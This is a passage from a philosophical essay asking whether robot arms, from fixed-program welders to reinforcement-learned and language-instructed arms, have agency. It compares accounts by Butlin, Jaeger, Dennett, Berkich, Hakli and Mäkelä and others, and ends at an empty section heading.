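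Arm 3 doesn't need to work to exist. If someone switches it off and stores it somewhere dry, it will probably still be an arm in ten years, whereas a cell falls apart when its chemistry stops. Arm 3 could best avoid overheating by never moving again, but no animal can meet its needs that way. The rule against overheating protects the motor but, like a rule that makes the arm signal for grease, it isn't part of a process by which the arm keeps itself going.

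An engineer could in principle build a robot arm that gets electricity only by finishing brackets, replaces its own worn gears, and seizes up permanently if it stands still for a week. Overheating would threaten the activity on which the arm's existence depends. Barandiaran and colleagues could hardly deny that this arm has a norm of its own just because it is made of steel, but they could still question whether it defines its own boundary.

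Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, would be harder to persuade. His argument comes down to this:

1. An agent must be able to set goals of its own.
2. Only a system that makes and maintains itself can do that, because staying in existence is then a goal that nobody gave it.
3. Algorithms do not make or maintain themselves, and their goals, data and surroundings come from people.
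4. So algorithms are not agents, even inside a robot.

Premise 3 is true of all four arms, but premise 2 is more doubtful. Self-maintenance explains very well how a bacterium can have a goal, but it doesn't follow that goals can't arise in any other way. People pursue many aims that do nothing for their survival, such as solving chess problems. Jaeger could reply that people can do this only because they are living things that already have a stake in the world. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument.

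Jaeger also argues that living things face a "large world" of scarce and ambiguous information, while an algorithm's world contains only well-defined data. A robot told to sort out the "good" brackets from a tray that also holds a coffee cup seems to face ambiguity too. Jaeger would presumably answer that the camera and software have turned the scene into numbers before the model processes it. But a person's eyes also turn light into nerve signals, so he needs to explain why only the numbers make the problem well defined.

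### Two meanings of autonomy

Jaeger grants that algorithms can have some autonomy but denies that they have agency. These positions are consistent because "autonomy" has a different meaning in engineering. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) quotes a technical definition that, like ISO's, is about working with little or no human intervention. Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) explains that older factory automation fixed both the goals and the means, and that engineers called a system autonomous when it had more flexibility about the means. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law" and once described self-governing cities. Many philosophers still use it for self-government, the capacity to live by rules that one has made or accepted. "Agentic" is similarly ambiguous, and *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns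 software engineers that their technical term differs from agency in philosophy.

A system can have either sort of autonomy without the other. If a feeder supplies the brackets, Arm 1 can weld all night in an empty building, so it needs very little supervision, but it doesn't govern itself at all. An apprentice whose foreman checks every seam needs a lot of supervision, but she still governs herself, because she can think a rule is stupid, argue about it, and quit.

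Some definitions fit neither meaning. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026), of the company Wyrde AI, calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds a revocable mandate over it, even if its goals came from someone else. An agent that acts under such a mandate is "delegated". By this definition, a factory arm is a delegated agent, if it is an agent at all, however rarely anyone checks on it.

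Self-government is a demanding standard for a robot, and arguably even for a cat. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) seek an intermediate standard. They describe agents as systems that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. An agent's actions must also be authentic, meaning that they stem from what that individual has experienced and learned. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that Mars rovers are agents because it is not up to the rovers whether or how they explore. The claim about how they explore is hard to reconcile with Berkich's description of rovers that choose their own routes. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could reply that people prescribed the method of choosing and that this method does not depend on any individual rover's past.

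This condition is hard for Arm 3 to meet. The arm has learned, but a firm can load the same frozen policy into fifty arms, forty-nine of which never took part in the training. Each arm's behaviour then comes from a shared training run, mostly in simulation, rather than from anything that happened to that arm. An arm that kept learning from its work at its own bin would come closer to meeting the condition.

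Rehak denies that any current AI system has agency. He thinks agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. Any randomness in a system's output is there because developers put it in. But his list combines agency with consciousness and moral responsibility, so a cat might fail it too. A robot that fails the whole list might still have the simpler kind of agency that cats have.

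### Learning what leads to what

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts with that simpler kind. He builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought, which requires learning. When a bird learns to peck at red pellets, a state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to cause pecking, because red pellets turned out to be good to eat. The learning requirement excludes thermostats, because a designer set up the connection between their internal states and their behaviour. Dennett asked why learning should matter more than design or evolution. Butlin admits there is more to say, but grants Dretske's requirement.

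Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are met by AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learns to respond selectively to features of its input, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system must come to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later.

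Arm 3's nudge shows how that can happen. Suppose a bracket lies flat in a corner of the bin. A direct grab works one time in five, and a failed grab ends the attempt, so with one point for a lift the grab is worth 0.2 points on average. A nudge earns nothing in itself but tips the bracket up, and a grip then works four times in five, which is worth 0.8. In Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, the system keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each move in each situation. After every move it corrects the estimate by some fraction of this error:

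error = reward now + *γ* × (estimate for the best next move) − (estimate for this move)

The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for a little less. With *γ* = 0.9 and an initial estimate of zero for the nudge, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72. If the system corrects by half the error each time, the estimate rises to 0.36, then to 0.54, and approaches 0.72. After one correction, the nudge ranks above the direct grab. The arm comes to prefer the nudge, which has never been rewarded itself, only because of the lifts that follow.

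So Arm 3 is an agent on Butlin's account. It remains one after the engineers freeze the policy, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. Arm 2 is not an agent, even with a planner. Butlin says the same of a robot programmed to run a particular maze efficiently, and of any system that plans with a model its programmer supplied, since neither has learned which actions lead to which outcomes. Arm 4 is not an agent either if it learned only from demonstrations, because each input came with the correct output and the arm's own outputs had no effect on what it saw next. Later training by trial and error could make it an agent.

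Whether Arm 3 counts as an agent depends heavily on how the engineers set up its training. If they had trained it on single grabs, with a fresh bin after every attempt, its moves would never have affected what it saw next. It would still have learned from rewards to lift brackets, but by Butlin's reasoning it would not be an agent.

Butlin's account also distinguishes between arms that move in exactly the same way. If engineers trained a new arm to copy Arm 3 by showing it the right move for each situation, Butlin would say the copy isn't an agent, because it learned to nudge brackets from Arm 3's example and not, as Arm 3 did, because nudging led to lifts. That difference is real, but anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will find it odd that two arms with the same abilities differ in agency. It also isn't obvious what Butlin should say about a third arm that runs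 a duplicate of Arm 3's policy file.

### Representing what would happen

*Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 article in *Mind & Language*, argues instead that the essential property of an agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to make counterfactual models of what would happen if it acted in different ways. A planner that computes where many possible moves would lead seems to do this. On this test, Arm 2 with a planner passes, and Arm 3 fails if its policy goes straight from the camera image to a movement, which is the reverse of Butlin's verdicts.

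*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) also supports the case for Arm 2's agency. It defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or rankings of such states. By these definitions, Arm 2's record of where the bracket lies is a belief and its stored target is a desire. This would supply what Berkich's reply to Baker left out, but only because the definitions allow a stored position to count as a belief or desire. Someone who thinks that wanting involves having a stake in the result will say that the paper has defined something other than desire. The paper also treats the usefulness of describing a system as an agent as good evidence that it is one, which won't persuade anybody who sides with Block against Dennett.

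The two tests can be combined. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that learning systems that also use a model of their surroundings to plan ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons. Arm 3 would have more than minimal agency if it had learned how brackets tip over and compared several moves before choosing one.

### Degrees of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that one test can do all the work and rates systems on five dimensions instead:

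- goal-directedness, or seeking out certain states and maintaining them against disturbance;
- autonomy, or starting its own behaviour and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning, which at a minimum requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

None of these features presupposes consciousness. Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for the rest, so a robot that moved at random would not be an agent however long it ran by itself. Dung holds that acting for reasons takes more than searching through possible moves. A system qualifies if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them, though there may be other ways to qualify.

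On this account, how the arms rank depends on which aspect of agency is compared. All of them can move steel, so they have more efficacy than a chatbot that only produces text. Arm 3 shows minimal planning and can work for a whole shift after someone starts it. Arm 4 can do more kinds of job but may be less autonomous than Arm 3, because it waits for a typed order, and Dung counts ChatGPT's dependence on prompts against its autonomy. Arm 1 holds its joints in position against disturbance, but it is at best a marginal case of agency, because attributing goals to it doesn't help predict what it will do to a bracket. As far as anyone can tell from their behaviour, none of the four reflects on its reasons.

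### Agency at a chosen level

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require less. An agent must be interactive, meaning it changes state in response to a stimulus. It must be autonomous, which here means only that it can also change state without a stimulus. It must also be adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

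Arm 1 is interactive because it responds to the clamp switch, and autonomous in this sense because it goes from one line of its program to the next by itself, but it never changes its rules. Arm 2 also follows a fixed rule, as its programmer can see. But a visitor who doesn't know about the camera sees the gripper take a new path each time and may conclude that its rules are changing. Arm 3 was adaptable during training, but an engineer who can inspect the frozen policy will find that it no longer changes. An operator who sees only brackets and grips might think it still adapts, for example if the policy keeps track of failed grips and tries something else.

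It is strange that a machine could become an agent because an observer knows less about it. Floridi and Sanders could answer that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others, and that the visitor has chosen a bad one. Even so, whether the machine counts as an agent would then depend largely on the choice of level rather than on the three conditions.

They extend the approach to morality. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect some threshold on the observed features, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were a contact force of 150 newtons, an adaptable arm that once pushed a worker harder than that would be an evil agent. Many readers will feel that this definition describes a safety rating rather than morality. They treat responsibility separately, and claim only that moral agents need not have free will or mental states. *Exploring Agentic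 Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) uses the same three conditions and adds normativity, but more cautiously calls the result "agenticness" and says it is highly debated whether engineered systems can ever have full agency.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every verdict about agency depends on choices the observer makes. Starting from conditions close to those of Barandiaran and colleagues, they argue that an observer has to decide where the system's boundary lies, which variables to use in tracing the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as pursuing that temperature. Arm 3 has a fixed policy if the observer draws the boundary around the arm alone, but it is part of a system that learns if the boundary includes the engineers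 who retrain it every month.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof. An answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame, but once a driver and a police officer agree to measure it relative to the road, there is a fact about how fast the car was going. Abel and colleagues also require only that a system have a boundary, which is weaker than the biological condition from Barandiaran and colleagues that a system define its own. If a cell does define its own boundary, at least one of the four choices isn't up to the observer.

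### The four arms compared

The verdicts below assume that Arm 3's policy is frozen and that Arm 4 learned only from demonstrations.

| What agency requires | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robust first-person perspective | No: it only replays positions | No: it can locate itself in the cell without thinking "I" | No: its policy links images to moves | No: responding to words is not self-awareness |
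| Making and maintaining itself | No: it lasts longer if it never works | No: people build and repair it | No: heat protection alone is not self-maintenance | No: its work does not sustain its body |
| A learning history of its own | No: it has learned nothing | No: its rules came from a programmer | Doubtful: many arms can share one training run | No: it learned from other arms' recordings |
| Learning from the later effects of its moves | No: it does not learn | No: even a planner uses a supplied model | Yes: it learned to nudge because lifts followed | No: each example came with the correct move |
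| Modelling the outcomes of possible actions | No: it computes one route | Yes, if it has a planner | Only if its policy predicts results | Unknown: it may only match orders to movements |
| Minimal goal-directedness | Marginal: only its joints resist disturbance | Yes, within a narrow task | Yes: it gets brackets out in varied ways | Yes, but it waits for orders |
| Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability at some level | No: its rules never change | Only to someone who can't see the camera or code | Yes in training, and afterwards only at some levels | Only at levels that leave out the fixed model |

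## Original and derived agency

On one view, a robot could pass several of these tests and still have no agency of its own. Whatever Arm 3 has learned to do, its agency would belong to the engineers, much as the threats in a letter belong to its writer. This view is based on a distinction that philosophers had already drawn about meaning.

### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Intentions have it, but so do beliefs, fears and road signs. John Searle and John Haugeland both distinguished derived intentionality from original intentionality, which Searle called "intrinsic". A stop sign means "stop" only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A driver's thought that she must stop has original intentionality, because it seems to be about stopping whether or not anyone interprets it.

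Dennett, who rejects the distinction, gave a clear example of derived meaning. An American firm builds a drinks machine with a coin tester that enters a certain state whenever it detects a quarter. Somebody then ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin has the same weight, size and metal. Although nothing inside the machine has changed, the state that meant "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter counts as a fake, because the machine's owners now want it to detect the local coin.

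Arm 2 is like the coin tester. If the firm sells the arm to a laboratory that studies bent brackets, dropping one into the bin will mean "keep this one" instead of "scrap".

Applied to agency, the distinction separates things that act in their own right from things that act only as extensions of a maker or user. A person would have original agency, and a robot would have at most derived agency.

### The operated android

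The philosopher Susan Wolf contrasts two kinds of attitude that are relevant to whose agency a machine's behaviour expresses. Reactive attitudes, such as gratitude and resentment, are responses to what other people do. The objective attitude is the one a mechanic takes to a car. It would be absurd to punish a car for not starting, even though its owner may be angry.

Wolf imagines an android that seems human in every way, although a programmer determines all its thoughts and choices day to day or even moment to moment. She concludes that only the objective attitude fits the facts, because the android is a vehicle for the programmer's plans.

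Berkich, of Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, disagrees in *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*. To respond like a person, the android would have to keep sending its programmer what it sees and hears, and she would have to keep sending back instructions. That makes her an operator and the android a remotely operated vehicle, like those that explore the sea floor. Since the android's agency is simply hers, resenting it amounts to resenting her, and anyone it insults can reasonably do so.

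People steered robot arms in this way to record the demonstrations for Arm 4. If one of them had used an arm to knock over a colleague's coffee, the colleague could fairly have blamed the operator. But nobody is at the controls when Arm 4 sorts brackets, so it is more like an android whose programmer stores instructions in it and then leaves it alone. Berkich argues that if such an android behaved exactly like a person, there would be no reason to treat it like a car, since whatever makes us think we are responsible would be equally true of it. If people could tell the android from a person by its behaviour, Wolf's conclusion would be plausible.

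This suggests an argument that machines are not agents: it is never rational to take the objective attitude to an agent, it is rational to take it to machines, and so machines aren't agents. At best, the argument covers only existing machines. To show that machines *can't* be agents, one would have to explain why no possible machine could deserve any other attitude. The first premise is also doubtful for simple agents. Nobody resents the warehouse cat for catching a mouse, so resentment is a better guide to moral agency than to agency in general.

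### The string trap and the guard robot

Berkich then asks whether a programmed machine inherits its programmer's agency, as an operated machine inherits its operator's. He imagines Ted, a paranoid survivalist who keeps a gun trained on his own door. After nodding off, Ted rigs strings and pulleys to fire the gun whenever the door opens. If the postman opens it and is killed, Ted is the one who belongs in a secure psychiatric hospital, because all the trap's agency comes from him.

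In a second version, Ted, a brilliant roboticist, builds a guard robot called R2D3, with cameras on a pole and three arms that end in automatic guns. It compares each face it detects with a database of friends. It also adapts by adding a face whenever Ted opens the door and talks to somebody in a normal tone. The regular postman is therefore safe. When he falls ill, a substitute walks into the yard, and R2D3, working perfectly, kills the substitute. Berkich thinks it would make no more sense to send R2D3 to the hospital than to send the strings. We would disable both machines, but only to prevent more accidents.

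He draws a general argument from these cases:

1. Necessarily, an agent has original agency.
2. Necessarily, if someone designed and programmed a thing, it has only derived agency.
3. Necessarily, a thing with only derived agency does not have original agency.
4. Every machine must have a design and a program.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

An obvious objection is that machines sometimes design and program other machines. The reply is that agency is then derived at two or more removes. Other machines get their methods from reward and punishment, or from a process of artificial evolution, and the reply is that their agency derives from whoever gave the rewards or directed the evolution. (That assumes training is enough like programming, which depends on how robots learn.)

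Berkich also considers machines that surprise their makers, or behave with unexpected good sense, as R2D3 would have done if it had spared the substitute. He answers that a complicated, adaptive design is still a design, so the designer gets the credit even if the result surprises her. He adds that if the argument is sound, most discussion of robot ethics is pointless.

### Testing the second premise

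Suppose that instead of building R2D3, Ted trains a guard dog to attack strangers, and it kills the substitute postman. Nobody would send the dog to a psychiatric hospital, just as nobody would send R2D3 to one. A court might order the dog destroyed to prevent another death, and Ted would still have to answer for this one. But the dog attacked the man, and very likely it wanted to. So blaming Ted for what the dog or the robot did shows that neither is a moral agent, but it doesn't show that either lacks agency of its own.

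Dogs pose another problem for the premise. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, describes guide dogs as a kind of technology, since people have bred and trained them for human purposes, and he observes that we praise both the trainer and the dog. A defender of the premise can answer that breeders and trainers only redirect an animal that already had aims. That seems right, but the premise includes the word "necessarily", so one possible counterexample would refute it. If engineers assembled a dog molecule by molecule, as an exact copy of a natural one, it would get hungry, dig for bones and growl at the postman. The premise implies that this dog would never do anything in its own right, even though its natural twin does exactly the same things as an agent.

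Agency is a capacity, and we normally find out whether something has a capacity, such as being able to swim, by looking at what it can do now. Some philosophers might still accept that agency depends on origin, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of where it came from. But banknotes are different, because they are genuine only under rules about who may print them.

The premise seems stronger than it is because "derived" can mean two things. It may mean that the agency *came from* someone else's work. Premise 2 is then trivially true of machines, but premise 3 is false, because what comes from someone else can become one's own. A fitter's skill is her own even though an instructor taught it to her. "Derived" may instead mean that the thing acts only as an *extension* of someone else, as the operated android does. Premise 3 is then true, but premise 2 does not follow just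 because the thing has a maker. Defending premise 2 requires showing, for each kind of machine, that the machine is only an extension.

This is easy to show for Ted's trap and Arm 1, and fairly easy for Arm 2. It is harder for Arm 3, because the engineers didn't plan the nudge. That doesn't make the arm an agent, but pointing out that engineers designed it isn't enough to defend the premise.

The reply about machines that build machines has the same ambiguity. Suppose a robot designs its successor, which designs another, and this continues for a thousand generations after the last human engineer has died. The last robot's agency did come from the engineer, but that is not very interesting. The claim that everything the robot does is still an extension of her own actions is much harder to believe.

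### Dennett's sleeper

Dennett attacked the distinction by questioning the human side of it. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and must sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for over four hundred years, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to take an interest. A fixed installation would be simplest, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there, so the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule.

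Because its owner is unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It must look for energy, avoid danger, and deal with other robots that have unconscious owners, perhaps by forming alliances. It will set its own subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century and turn out badly for its owner. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission. Yet anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot never really plans or decides anything.

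Dennett then argued that people are in the same position as the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines for their genes. Like the sleeper, genes cannot act quickly or intelligently to protect themselves, and a body does this for them. People also pursue interests that conflict with those of their genes, for example when they decide not to have children. So if the robot's intentionality is derived because the robot exists to serve something else's interests, human intentionality is derived too.

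Dennett held that human intentionality is real although it is derived, so people do mean and decide things. If he is right, and the same is true of agency, then people are agents without having original agency, and premise 1 of the argument against machines is false.

Dennett admitted an awkward difference between the sleeper, who planned the robot, and genes, which plan nothing and have interests only metaphorically. It seems odd that real thoughts should get their meaning from such a source. He answered that natural selection can favour a design for a particular reason without anything representing that reason. For example, hearts spread because they pump blood well, not because of their rhythm.

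### Replies to Dennett

In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Adams and Aizawa find four claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since if original and derived intentionality are not distinct, it is unclear what he adds by calling human intentionality derived.

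Adams and Aizawa think signs and language get their meaning from thoughts. They point out that if thoughts got their meaning from language instead, language would have the underived meaning that Dennett says cannot exist. They also note that any innate knowledge people have doesn't represent anything *for* their genes, because genes don't use it.

Dennett's comparison has a gap, because a written shopping list gets its meaning from shoppers who read it, but genes don't read anybody's thoughts. Dennett could reply that the sleeper doesn't read the robot's maps either. But the sleeper had a purpose in giving the robot the ability to make maps, whereas genes had none in giving people the ability to think.

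Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, questions Dennett's claim that human intentionality derives from natural selection. That can be true only if selection helps to explain human intentionality, and the philosopher Elliott Sober doubts that selection explains why any creature has the traits it has. Suppose a mutation gives an animal sharper teeth, and she passes them on to her daughter, while her blunt-toothed brother starves. The daughter has sharp teeth because of mutation and inheritance, and would have had them even if her uncle had lived. On this view, selection removes some creatures but doesn't explain the traits of the survivors. Other philosophers, including Nanay himself in earlier work, think that selection over many generations can explain such traits, as Dennett's claim requires, but the dispute is open.

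Nanay's other objection is that helping to explain something isn't enough to make that thing derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his care. A programmer's design is enough by itself to explain what a computer is for. But natural selection acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, not on the person's own heart, so it explains what that heart is for only if it is the same kind of thing as theirs.

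Nanay argues that there is no good way to say what makes two biological traits the same kind. Appealing to a shared function is circular, because the function is what needed explaining. Shape doesn't work, since a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent doesn't work either, because an eagle's wing descends from an ancient amphibian's foreleg and is not a foreleg. He thinks that counting only recent ancestors is circular too, because we can't say how recent they must be without asking when the function changed.

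Dennett might avoid this problem by limiting how many generations count. To find out what an eagle's wing is for, a biologist could ask how its ancestors' forelimbs helped them over the last thousand generations. She would have to recognise forelimbs, but she wouldn't have to know beforehand that they were for flying. The cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but Dennett could accept that, since he thinks there is sometimes no fact about what a trait is for.

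Nanay concludes only that Dennett's shortcut fails, and that anyone who wants to defend machines has to study how they work. He doesn't claim that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours. By his standard for derivation, the engineers' design is enough to explain why Arm 3 is for lifting brackets. But nobody designed it to nudge them, so the design alone may not explain what the nudge is for.

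Fred Dretske, whose learning requirement Butlin adopts, told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it from the moment of its creation. On this view, what the robot learned in its first days or years of service could give its internal states a meaning that no engineer had assigned. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that any line between the period of learning and the period of use would be arbitrary. People have no such line, but Arm 3 has something like one, on the day the engineers freeze its policy.

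### Where an aim came from and whose it is now

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can learn, work without supervision and set themselves sub-goals. But she argues that these sub-goals serve larger goals, which belong to the people who set them. She concludes that machines can have a minimal kind of agency, but not moral agency.

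Her main example is mental health monitoring software that may overestimate a patient's risk of self-harm when the signs are ambiguous. The designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help explains why this makes sense, whereas the workings of the program do not. Similarly, studying Arm 3's policy might show that the arm slows down near the bin wall, but the engineers' wish to avoid collisions explains why that is a good idea.

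Popa bases her idea of minimal agency on Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, but unlike them she allows people to supply a system's norms. On her account, an animal's goals are survival and reproduction, while a machine's are those of a research programme. She thus agrees with Berkich that a machine's purposes are derived, but disagrees that this rules out every kind of agency.

Popa's account explains well how a machine got its goals, but it is less convincing about whose goals they are later. She considers artificial organisms that scientists might design to reproduce because this takes fewer resources than making each generation from scratch. She says the aims of the research project would explain the offspring's behaviour. But suppose the project ends, the scientists die, and a thousand generations later the organisms are still feeding and swimming away from toxins. The project explains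 how they began, but it seems a poor explanation of why one of them is avoiding a toxin now, since the toxin would kill it and nobody is left who cares whether it survives.

None of the four arms is like that. If the firm closes and leaves Arm 3 running, the arm will empty its bin and perhaps keep probing it until someone cuts the power. Its purpose of lifting brackets came from the firm, and nothing since has given it a purpose of its own. A person, however, can make a borrowed aim their own. A woman may take up welding because her father insists, then come to love it and defend it when he later wants her to do something else. What she has done with the aim, including thinking about it and deciding to keep it, seems to make it hers.

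### People whose values someone installed

Sometimes, though, the origin of an aim seems to matter even if the person now endorses it. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes two academics, Ann and Beth. Ann happily works on philosophy for twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth is just as talented but values many other things more, for reasons she has examined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with a copy of Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her life when she reflects on it critically. Yet Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not.

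Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply this idea to robots. For the sake of argument, they grant that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on its values. They deny that this would necessarily make it responsible for what it did. In outline, their reasoning is:

1. A robot is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
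2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on a value that it cannot shed, unless it arranged this itself.
3. A robot needs at least one objective from its makers, such as a reward to maximise, or it would do nothing and learn nothing.
4. It cannot shed that objective.
5. So a robot that acts on such an objective is not autonomous, and its responsibility is undermined.

They care about how something comes to have its values, and they think that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. They do not argue that robots are unfree simply because they are programmed, since they accept that genes and upbringing may determine what people are like. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then begins to doubt what he is doing and ends up as a peace activist. They ask whether one could even imagine a robot that got bored with factory work and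 took up mathematics.

Premise 4 is hard to reconcile with what Hakli and Mäkelä have granted. A robot that can examine its values and adopt those with the best reasons behind them might examine its original objective and drop it. They could answer that the objective would also guide the examination, so the robot would never find a reason to drop it. That may be true of some designs, but they would need to show it.

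Premise 2 causes difficulties for people too. Unlike Beth, who had her own values before she was brainwashed, a new robot has no earlier values to lose. Mele extends his account to such cases by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain values already fixed. He says that these values are also compelled, and that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. But then evolution can compel too, and every baby is born with a fear of pain that it didn't choose and will never entirely lose. Hakli and Mäkelä could point out that adults can resist such feelings, as hunger strikers do. The difference between people and robots would then be one of degree, depending on how much of what someone does comes from values they can't shed.

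The reward is also a questionable example of a robot's value. Hakli and Mäkelä treat it as a pro-attitude that guides the robot's learning and therefore its later behaviour. But Arm 3 works without a reward now that its policy is frozen, so the engineers imposed a set of habits on it rather than a value.

Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about autonomy and responsibility. Beth still acts after the brainwashing. She writes papers for reasons she can explain, and nobody would say that the dean wrote them. Her case therefore supports the view that installed values can reduce responsibility, but it counts against premise 2 of Berkich's argument, that being engineered by other people leaves a thing with no agency of its own.

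Derk Pereboom uses manipulation cases to argue that people aren't morally responsible for their actions if determinism is true. In his best-known argument, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In the first version, neuroscientists adjust his brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his family and community trained him to be selfish before he could resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't morally responsible in the first version and that none of the changes makes a relevant difference, so he isn't responsible in the fourth either.

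Plum's first three histories roughly match Wolf's android, a programmed robot and a trained robot, respectively. A compatibilist can resist the argument by finding a relevant difference between the histories, or by insisting that even the manipulated Plum is responsible as long as he responds to reasons. If Pereboom is right, neither robots nor people have this kind of responsibility. But Plum acts for reasons in every version, so whether he is responsible is again a separate question from whether he is an agent.

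### A robot arm holding the world

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, used a real robot called PERI to argue that no robot can be a moral agent. PERI holds a globe, and keeping hold of it represents doing something good, while dropping it represents doing something bad. According to Sullins, Bringsjord argues that PERI does whatever its programmers wrote into its program. They could add a random factor to make it surprise them, but then chance would determine whether the globe falls, so PERI doesn't freely choose in either case.

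Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people's goals and beliefs, so Bringsjord's reasoning would imply that people aren't moral agents either. Sullins concludes that moral agency can't depend on a strong kind of free will that people may lack.

Florence Simon (2020) defends Bringsjord in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*. She argues that no one explicitly programs a human being, since parents don't choose each of their child's genes, whereas programmers determine everything a robot can do. She also cites twin research to show that the environment doesn't fully control people. If one identical twin is depressed, the other has about a 50% chance of depression, compared with about 25% for fraternal twins.

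The twin figures don't help her much. They suggest that genes matter as well as surroundings, but nobody chooses their genes, and a person controlled by her genes is no freer than one controlled by her surroundings. Simon's point about explicit programming is better, though it is less true of Arm 3 than of PERI. It would also have the strange consequence that, if parents could one day choose every gene, a child might lack free will because of her parents' choices, while a child who had the same genes by chance would have it.

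Another answer to Bringsjord is that he overlooks the possibility that a system might choose by a process of its own that is neither random nor a list of someone else's decisions. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, agrees that randomness is not choice. For free will, he requires an internal means of choosing between options, a self that does the choosing, and some real chance that more than one option will occur. *Can AI systems have free will?* drops the last requirement, arguing that free will needs neither indeterministic algorithms nor unpredictable behaviour, and that we should ask whether a system's behaviour is best explained by treating it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives.

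On that account, PERI has nothing to choose if its program simply contains the instruction to drop the globe, but having a program is not itself the problem. A planner that compares many routes to a bracket at least has alternatives, although someone wrote the method of comparison. Whether this comparison amounts to choosing is the same question as whether a stored target amounts to a desire, and randomness has no bearing on it.

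### What each side must say about people

The view that a maker's design rules out original agency implies that if people turned out to be artefacts, as Putnam imagined, none of them would ever have acted in their own right. A defender could reply that only detailed programming rules out original agency. That reply is sensible, but the view would then no longer apply to all machines, because engineers didn't program every detail of Arm 3's behaviour.

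Bringsjord's position is more consistent than Sullins's reply suggests. His *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be* (1994) predicts that machines will pass ever harder tests of conversation, but denies that people are automata, partly because of free will. So he can say that his dilemma applies to robots and not to us. But he then has to defend the view that human choices come from neither a mechanism nor chance, and many philosophers doubt that there is a third source.

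Dennett's view has different drawbacks. If human minds are like the coin tester in Panama, people have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean, and the meaning of a thought could change without any change inside the thinker. Where two interpretations of a thought fit equally well, no deeper fact would settle which was right. Dennett was happy with this, but someone who feels sure that she is thinking about her sister, and that no rival interpretation could be equally good, will find it hard to accept.

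Hakli and Mäkelä must allow that history can also reduce the autonomy of people, such as someone whose parents instilled values so deeply that she can't question them. Many people already accept this. Those who think a robot could have agency of its own must accept that human agency gets no special standing from its origins. On that view, if a person is an agent and Arm 3 is not, the reason must be something the arm lacks now, not that it has a manufacturer.

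## Robots that learn their behaviour

To train a robot arm, a person writes a standard of success, and a computer searches for a policy that meets it. The trainer may have no idea what that policy will be, so whether the arm's moves express her intentions depends on how much of its behaviour the standard determines. People who attribute a trained robot's agency to its trainers are assuming that training is much like programming, in which a person writes the instructions that the arm follows.

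### Two standards of success

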